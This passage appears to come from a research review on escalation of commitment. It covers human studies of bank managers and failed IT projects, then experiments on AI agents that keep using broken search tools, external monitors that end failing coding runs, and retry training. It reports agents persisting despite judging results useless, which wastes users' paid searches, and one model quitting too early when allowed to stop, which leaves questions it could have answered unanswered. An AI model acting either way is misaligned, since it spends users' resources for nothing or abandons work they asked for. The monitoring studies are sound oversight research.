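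Pala and colleagues tested aids that leave more of this work to the decision-maker. Students played directors of a supermarket chain who had strongly supported a discounting strategy. After learning that it was performing badly, they could invest up to €1 million more. Some received a list of important business factors, and others received a causal loop diagram, which shows how such factors affect one another, including cases where an effect feeds back to its cause.

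| Aid | Students | Average investment before bad news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | €774,000 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | 47 | €747,000 | €489,000 |
| Causal loop diagram | 31 | €760,000 | €433,000 |

Students with the diagram invested 31% less after the bad news than those with no aid, but the difference of about €190,000 could plausibly range from €20,000 to €360,000. The diagram was not clearly better than the list, so most of the benefit may have come from seeing which factors mattered. The results cover only 116 of the 168 students, and the three groups are uneven. Dropout could have affected the comparison if students left for reasons related to the task.

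### Replacing the decision-maker

Replacing the original decision-maker doesn't always reduce escalation, even though the new person has no earlier choice to justify. In Dunegan and colleagues' experiment, 30 of 60 people responsible for the original decision continued, compared with 26 of 58 who had taken over from a predecessor. Replacement would have helped after praise but, if anything, done harm after criticism. A replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which FORRT lists as mixed, directly tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

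Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found conditions under which keeping the same decision maker is better than bringing in a new one. They presented a project from the start as a real option, an investment that gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. People who first assessed the project this way took later bad news more seriously and escalated less. Presumably they had learned at the outset which event would decide whether to continue, while a newcomer would have to work out its importance later. This framing resembles a stopping rule, but people understand it as part of the original plan.

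### New managers and bad loans

Banks provide field evidence because their accounts show when managers admit that a loan has gone bad. A bank first makes a provision, setting money aside for expected losses, and later writes off what it can't recover. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted higher provisions and more write-offs, but not the reverse, which makes it less likely that the managers had simply lost their jobs because of the bad loans.

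New managers may have judged the loans more objectively, but they also had a reason to record losses early. They could blame the losses on their predecessors, and later results would look better against the lower base. A bank can also write off one loan and still lend more to the same borrower, so admitting a loss doesn't necessarily end a failing commitment.

*The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2024) examined lending by government-controlled banks in India. These banks must retire their chief executives at 60, which led 11 of the 27 to change chief executive during the global financial crisis. The timing of these changes was unrelated to the executives' performance. During this period, the central bank let banks restructure loans, for example by giving borrowers more time, without setting aside money for the likely losses. An executive near the end of a term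 could therefore keep reported profits high and leave the losses to a successor, whereas a new executive would probably still be in office when the losses emerged.

Tantri classed borrowers as weak if their earnings before the crisis had not covered their interest payments. Banks with a new chief executive were 1.1 percentage points (28.9%) less likely to make a loan to a given weak borrower in any quarter, which implies a rate of about 2.7% instead of 3.8%. These banks were also 29.6% less likely to restructure weak borrowers' loans.

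Tantri found that under new executives, lending to weak borrowers also fell relative to lending to other borrowers, which suggests that the new executives were not simply being cautious. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) notes that a new chief executive may change a bank's policies for self-protection, because outsiders find it hard to tell how risky the bank's business is. When auditors later examined the loans, they found larger hidden losses at the banks that had kept their old executives. Changing the executive made no significant difference in normal times, or at banks so short of capital that admitting losses could have threatened their survival. These exceptions suggest that replacement worked by changing the executive's incentives, and that it fails when the successor has the same incentives as the predecessor.

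A bank can also change incentives by reassigning staff, without waiting for someone to retire. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank in Argentina whose loan officers managed business borrowers and rated their credit risk. The bank's policy was to move officers to different borrowers after about three years.

At the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, businesses rated 1 (the safest) and 2 were equally likely to default, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to take over soon, those rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1. The officers' ratings became more informative even when the officer ended up staying, so the prospect of a successor was enough. Ratings that a computer calculated from financial data showed no such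 change.

Rotation probably encouraged honest reporting by making it riskier for officers to hide bad news. The bank still penalized officers who reported problems, and those who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed 15% fewer businesses. But the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem. If hiding bad news does no harm unless a successor exposes it, reporting it is better for the officer's career when the chance of exposure is above 50% (if exposure does twice the damage) or 25% (if it does four times the damage). These results concern reporting, although the bank's lending also became more responsive to the ratings.

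### Rescued software projects

For *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed 42 information systems auditors about projects that had escalated and then recovered or ended. They asked about twelve factors that earlier research had linked to de-escalation, and no single factor always turned a project around. In most cases, a senior manager, an internal auditor or an outside consultant started the change. Auditors may overestimate their own role, and interviews about these projects can't show how often the same actions failed elsewhere.

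In *De-escalating Information Technology Projects*, Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport. They divided the city's retreat into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the plan, finding an alternative, and carrying out an exit.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* gives the chronology of the Denver airport's automated baggage system. In April 1992, Denver awarded a $175.6 million contract for a system of 3,100 automated carts to serve the whole airport. Two years later, with the airport already late, the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. So much went wrong that the testers had to stop, and reporters saw clothes lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely but at first insisted that the airport could not open until the baggage system worked. He eventually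 accepted a manual system of tugs and carts, with a smaller semi-automated system for one concourse. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and almost $2 billion over budget.

The mayor kept the goal of opening the airport but gave up the method. He changed course without a new decision-maker taking over, after the public failure had made the problem hard to deny and the manual system had given him an alternative. It is unclear from this case whether the failure or the alternative mattered more.

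The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project shows that a newcomer may not stop a failing project. Peter Rawlins became chief executive in November 1989 and says he doubted the project from the beginning. He raised his concerns, decided he could do little about a project with so much support, and let it continue for more than three years. The account mentioned earlier, in which he kept hearing that everything was fine, is incomplete, because warnings did reach him. By mid-1992 he knew that modifying the software had already cost £14 million instead of the planned £1 million and was only half finished. But consultants had reviewed Taurus in 1991 and called it feasible, which gave him and the board a reason to continue.

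An independent review of California's child-support computer system concluded in January 1997 that the project's problems would probably never be solved, but the state took another ten months to cancel it. Outside reviewers can start a change of course, but someone with the authority to stop the project still has to act on their findings.

### Which measures have the best evidence

The ranking below gives more weight to field data, repeated results and studies of experienced decision-makers than to single experiments with students. It is approximate because the studies measured escalation in different ways.

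| Measure, strongest evidence first | How it affects the decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New decision-maker | Takes it away from the original person | Worked with executives and in Indian banks, but other experiments are mixed |
| Stopping rule written by someone else | Takes it away only if nobody can override the rule | Worked with executives, though not completely |
| Planned rotation | Changes incentives | Good evidence of more honest reporting, from one bank |
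| Information about causes and alternatives | Informs | Helped in several experiments but did little for executives |
| Self-set targets and budgets | Inform, unless someone else enforces them | Mixed, and budgets can end good projects |
| Outside review | Informs | Interviews and case studies |
| Process accountability | Changes incentives | One success, then two failures to repeat it |
| Less threatening failure | Changes incentives | One success and one result in the opposite direction |
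| List of advantages and disadvantages | Informs | No clear benefit in a direct test |

Most of these experiments included only failing projects, so any measure that makes people stop more often looks beneficial. A rule that ended every project at the first bad result would do very well in them, but in practice it would also end many good projects. Dunegan and colleagues' question about the lowest acceptable odds avoids this problem because it can reveal excessive caution as well as escalation. Tantri's evidence also covers more than refused loans. Businesses that borrowed from banks with new executives increased their investment faster than those that borrowed from banks with old ones, which suggests that the new executives were not just more reluctant to lend.

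## Measures that reduced persistence in agents

Information alone did little to stop experienced executives from escalating, and the same has mostly been true of agents. Software that enforces a stopping rule has worked better.

### Useless results that don't end the search

Zhang and colleagues tested both on the question-answering agents described earlier, which have eight actions per question. Each question needs facts from two of ten paragraphs. They simulated a broken search tool by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In one condition the tool failed throughout. In the others it recovered after one, two or three failures, broke down from the third result onward, or worked normally. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always abandoning the tool or by never abandoning it.

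After each result, a copy of the agent said in one word whether the result was useful. Every model with recorded judgments called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. All but one called a relevant paragraph useful at least 77% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't just dismissing every result.

The models rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on 1 of 292 questions, the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. When the software made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right (40%) because it could answer them from memory.

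Misjudged chances of success may have contributed to the agents' persistence. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances if it answered immediately. But these misjudgments don't fully explain Llama's persistence, because it answered immediately at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured doing so.

Counting how often agents stop doesn't reveal why they stop. An agent that always answers on its sixth action will have seen many failures by then if the tool is broken, but it would have stopped anyway. The researchers therefore compared decisions made at the same step:

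Δ is the probability that the agent answers if it judged every result so far useless, minus the probability that it answers if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

Δ is positive if an agent stops because failures have accumulated. If it stops at a set time regardless of results, the two probabilities are equal and Δ is zero. A negative value means that the agent stops more often when it has already found something, which can be sensible. Without intervention, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A separate analysis that controlled for earlier useful results found that each additional useless result barely changed the probability that the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models would answer.

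### Telling the agent more

The researchers then changed the instructions. The table gives success averaged over the six conditions, and the range of Δ across the models.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% | −0.32 to +0.01 |
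| Permission, budget and countdown | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Permission and a written stopping rule | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% | −0.31 to +0.09 |
| Budget and a price per search | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% | −0.19 to +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | not tested | −0.24 to −0.14 |
| Enforced stopping rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% | +0.33 to +0.37 |
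| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% | +0.19 to +0.27 |

Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B stop too readily. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

Telling all four models their action budget, and that an unanswered question counts as wrong, raised their success. But when the tool was broken, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the budget was doubled, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and made about twice as many searches, with no gain in success. Waiting until the last action is harmless if searches are free, but it is still escalation if the user pays for each one.

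The written rule was to stop after five useless results in a row. Only Llama and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. Some executives similarly ignored a ready-made rule for withdrawing a failing product. The smaller models still answered at the deadline when each search carried a penalty of 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They also kept searching when given a running count of useless results, even when the prompt asked them to weigh continuing against answering.

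Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception on success. On 200 questions, stating the price raised its success rate from 51.8% to 66.3%, above the 61.1% it reached under the enforced rule. Part of the gain over the enforced rule may come from fixes for formatting errors, which the earlier runs lacked. The model answered nearly every question, but as with the other models, a longer run of failures did not make it more likely to stop.

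Other researchers have let agents abandon the task itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) compared a standard prompt with one that let the agent quit at any time and one that required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from its next action. The paper concludes that selective quitting makes agents safer. This benefit concerns dangerous actions, and a rule based on harm would give an agent no reason to leave a harmless method that has no chance of working.

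Any permission to quit should also be tested on tasks the agent should finish, like the paired tasks in *AgentAbstain*. Otherwise, an agent that always quit would get a perfect score, even though it would fail every task it should finish.

### Enforcing the stop

Under the enforced rule, the harness disables searching after the agent judges five consecutive results useless, so the agent can only answer. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the other results are more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points in the four open models and from 50.1% to 59.8% in Claude Haiku 4.5. With the rule in place, doubling the budget barely changed when agents stopped.

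Some of this gain came from making agents answer at all. The researchers also ran the rule on random "useless" signals, which were as frequent as the agent's own but came at arbitrary moments. For the three smaller models, the real judgments beat the random ones by 1.1, 2.9 and 2.1 points, out of total gains of 4.5, 6.4 and 2.6. Good timing explains between about a quarter and four fifths of the improvement. A crude check of whether a result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgment.

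Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, sometimes stopped in response to the evidence. When the tool was broken, it answered 69 of 100 questions by itself. The rule raised its success in that condition from 40% to 51%, but its average over all six conditions rose only from 63.2% to 65.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training an agent to search didn't have the same effect. Search-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning on similar questions, used up its budget on 45% of questions when the tool was broken. A reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop earlier, but it answered before seeing a real result on 47% of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures.

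In all these tests, an agent that stopped using the tool had to answer from memory. To see whether agents would change method if they had another one, the researchers added a slower backup search that always worked. With the main tool broken, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions. Llama had switched by then on only 17%, and it answered just 5% of questions correctly. When the harness disabled the main tool after five useless results, which forced agents to change method but not to abandon the question, Llama's success rate rose to 22% and Qwen3-8B's rose from 37% to 48%.

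How much the rule harms success depends on how long the tool stays broken. When the tool worked normally or recovered within three failures, the rule stayed within the researchers' five-point margin of harm in 18 of 20 tests on the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule stopped the agent just before the search would have worked. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%.

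For Qwen3-8B, the rule gains 14.6 points when the tool never recovers and loses 21.3 when it recovers after five failures. If those were the only two possibilities, the rule would help on average only if more than roughly 59% of the failures were permanent. For Qwen3-32B, which answers better from memory, the break-even point is roughly 36%. A ready-made rule for executives has the same weakness, in that it can do harm when the trouble is temporary.

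### Ending a run from outside

Coding agents have no equivalent of a plainly useless search result, so a monitor has to predict failure from the work itself. This could avoid a lot of wasted work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs and found that the decisive step typically came 28% of the way through. In 40 of the runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent's first edit.

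Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to predict when an agent's run will fail. The training data were completed runs, labelled by whether the final code passed its tests. Each model reads the agent's three most recent actions and their results at the fifth step and every third step after that. It ends the run when its estimate of the chance of failure passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would stop no more than 5% of successful practice runs. They tested the models on two collections of software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

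| Problems and agent | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% |

On Verified, the monitor kept nearly all the runs that would have succeeded because it rarely intervened. It stopped only 5% of Luna's failing runs there and none of Sonnet's. On Pro, it ended 40 of the 144 Luna runs that would have succeeded, more than five times the intended share. The cost per solved problem still fell, because total spending dropped by about 45%. This tradeoff suits someone with many problems to solve and a limited budget, but not someone who needs a particular problem solved.

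Claude Opus 5, a larger model, ranked Sonnet's runs by likelihood of failure more accurately than the small monitor did, but it was a worse monitor overall because running it raised the cost per solved problem by 35%.

Stopping a run saves money, but solving the problem requires another attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a fresh start by the same model. The new copy receives none of the old conversation. It can inspect the interrupted attempt's code changes, which are not applied by default, and decide whether to use them. The researchers chose this design after noticing that written summaries led the new copy to adopt the old attempt's faulty reasoning.

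When the monitor was set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting with the old code raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the old code gave 66.8%, so those second attempts did little more than make up for the successes the monitor had prevented. When the monitor was set to stop only about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it cut token use by 15% to 20% across four models, but it stopped too few runs for restarts to help much.

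Giving the task to a fresh copy of the model is the closest parallel to replacing a human decision-maker, although a new manager may bring different incentives and knowledge, while the fresh copy is the same model. The fresh copy's advantage comes from not seeing the record of the first try. In the cube-sorting test, a fresh copy that did receive this record kept lowering cubes onto the lid.

Restarting with a fresh copy of the agent helps only if the run was failing for a reason that another run can avoid. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's apparent skill remains when it has to separate good and bad runs of the same model on the same task. If a monitor only recognizes hard tasks, abandoning those tasks can save money, but restarting them would mostly produce another failure.

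### Training agents to recover

Two studies from 2024 tried to teach models to recover from mistakes. *Stream of Search* trained a small model on written-out searches for solutions to a number puzzle, including dead ends and backtracking. That model solved more puzzles than one trained only on the best paths. Ye and colleagues trained models on mathematics solutions that included mistakes and immediate corrections. These models were more accurate than ones trained on flawless solutions.

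Later methods let models learn from their own mistakes. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its first answer in a second turn without outside feedback. The paper's own method trains a coding agent on retries. When the agent's code fails its tests, the software restores the original files, shows the agent the failed code and the test results, and has it try again. The researchers trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and tested them on 500 problems.

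| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two attempts | First failures fixed by the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Retries without the failed code or test results | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Retries with both | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

The third row matters most because it shows whether extra attempts during training help by themselves. They slightly improved the first attempt but not the retry, so the agent seems to have learned to use the report of its failure.

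Before training on retries, the model did worse on a second attempt when it saw its failed code and the test results. The original model fixed 11.6% of its failures with this information and 13.7% when it started again without it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the figures were 15.7% and 18.6%. After training on retries, the model did better with the information (19.0%) than without it (17.0%). With only the failed code, it fixed 15.7%, so seeing the code helped only when the test results came with it.

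A failed attempt earns zero even if the retry succeeds. When the researchers instead gave both attempts credit for the eventual success, the share of failures fixed fell from 20.4% to 17.7%, though they ran each version only once. Scoring the attempts separately is like judging a manager separately on each decision. The agent can't change the first attempt's score by what it does later, unlike the manager whose job depended on the first division's recovery. LaMer, another method that Liufu and colleagues describe, does count later outcomes towards earlier attempts. That could encourage an agent to use a first attempt to gather information, but it risks rewarding the attempt's mistakes.

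Training on retries might also help with the rare switches in the chest game, where reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model to use the hammer because the model almost never tried it. Retries guarantee that training includes many attempts made after a failure, some of them successful. But FC-SWE didn't test whether an agent would give up a failing method on its own, because the software started each retry. It did so only after code had failed its tests, so no good attempt ended early. An agent working for a user seldom has such a reliable signal of failure.

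### Undoing what rested on a mistake

When agents in failed runs noticed a problem, their new plans usually kept the false belief that had caused it. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) introduces software to remove such beliefs from agents that search the web and write reports. The software records which sources support each claim and which plans and draft passages depend on that claim. If strong enough evidence later contradicts a conclusion, the software withdraws it and anything that depended only on it.

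The software also includes a check meant to prevent bad commitments. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model estimates how hard it would be to undo and how likely later research is to expose an error in it. If the conclusion would be hard to undo and later research is unlikely to expose an error, the agent has to wait before accepting it.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the agent had to start from the least plausible of five beliefs, the share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. Across four models, the share of expected findings that the reports included also rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the work took 14% longer.

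Most of the fall in overturned conclusions probably comes from the blocking, because a withdrawal can only happen after the evidence has overturned the conclusion. The main results don't show how many sound conclusions the software held back. The reports became more complete and more accurate, so the delays can't have done much harm overall, although the researchers chose the best of a few settings.

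Each accepted conclusion has a condition that would invalidate it. These conditions resemble the minimum targets that Simonson and Staw's participants set in advance, except that the software applies them, so the agent can't reinterpret them when it gets bad news.

### Keeping the error in the record

Failed actions in a transcript can lead an agent to repeat them, which is a reason to delete or rewrite them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone cleans up the transcript but leaves the mistake's effects in place.

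In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, stopped them two-thirds of the way through the task, changed the transcript, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored a few of the squares that still needed the right value, usually including the one with the wrong entry.

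| Transcript | Squares filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| With an empty note of the same length | 50.6% |
| With a true note giving the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show the agent entering the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two transcripts contained the same correct value, but agents did worse with the rewritten one than with no change. The rewritten record showed a square as finished, so agents had no reason to return to it. That can't be the whole explanation, since most of the loss came from other squares. Many runs also hit the step limit, and the true note differed from the rewritten record in other ways besides being true. For example, it came from the user and said that work remained.

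A second experiment varied the actual outcome as well as the record. After an agent changed an app's database, the researchers either kept or undid the change, and separately made the record report success or failure. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
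| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

Agents did better when the record was true. When the original change had added an entry to the database, a false report of failure also led Claude Sonnet 5 to add it again 51% of the time, compared with 4% when the record correctly reported success.

Neither experiment tested deleting the error, but they suggest why the restarts described above can safely discard old conversations. Both Liufu and colleagues' retries and the fresh copies in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* begin with the original files, so no hidden damage remains. An agent that has sent an email or charged a card can't start again in this way, and any agent that takes over from it needs to know what happened.

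### When the repairs are the mistake

An agent can also persist by revising too much. Many systems have one model check an answer and another repair it, again and again, until the checker is satisfied. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, worked out when such a loop should end. Suppose the current answer is right with probability b. A repair fixes a wrong answer with probability α and breaks a right one with probability β. One more repair is expected to help only if

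(1 − b) × α > b × β,

which means that b is below α / (α + β). If repairs fix 30% of wrong answers and break 10% of right ones, the loop should stop once the answer is at least 75% likely to be right. If they break 60%, it should stop at 33%. A fixed number of rounds ignores this comparison, just as a spending limit ignores what the remaining work is worth.

The researchers estimated α and β from up to 300 labelled repairs and updated b after each round of eight votes by the checker. They also tried a simpler rule that replaces the best answer so far only if a new one receives at least five more votes. In the two "stress" settings below, they deliberately gave the repair model unsuitable instructions.

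| Setting (grade-school mathematics) | No repair | Five repairs | Estimated stopping rule | Five-vote rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs usually help | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Stress, reasonable checker | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Stress, very poor checker | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, the stopping rule beats five repairs by 61 points, but its result is within the margin of error of leaving the first answer alone. Almost all of its benefit there comes from preventing the damage that repairs do. In the third row, the checker could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so the rule's estimates failed too. Where repairs help, stopping early lowers the score. The estimated rule scores 3 points below five repairs, and the five-vote rule scores 6.5 points below.

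Like a revision penalty, the five-vote rule raises the threshold for changing an answer, but it applies at run time rather than during training. It protects correct answers from a bad repairer but also keeps some wrong answers that one more revision would have fixed.
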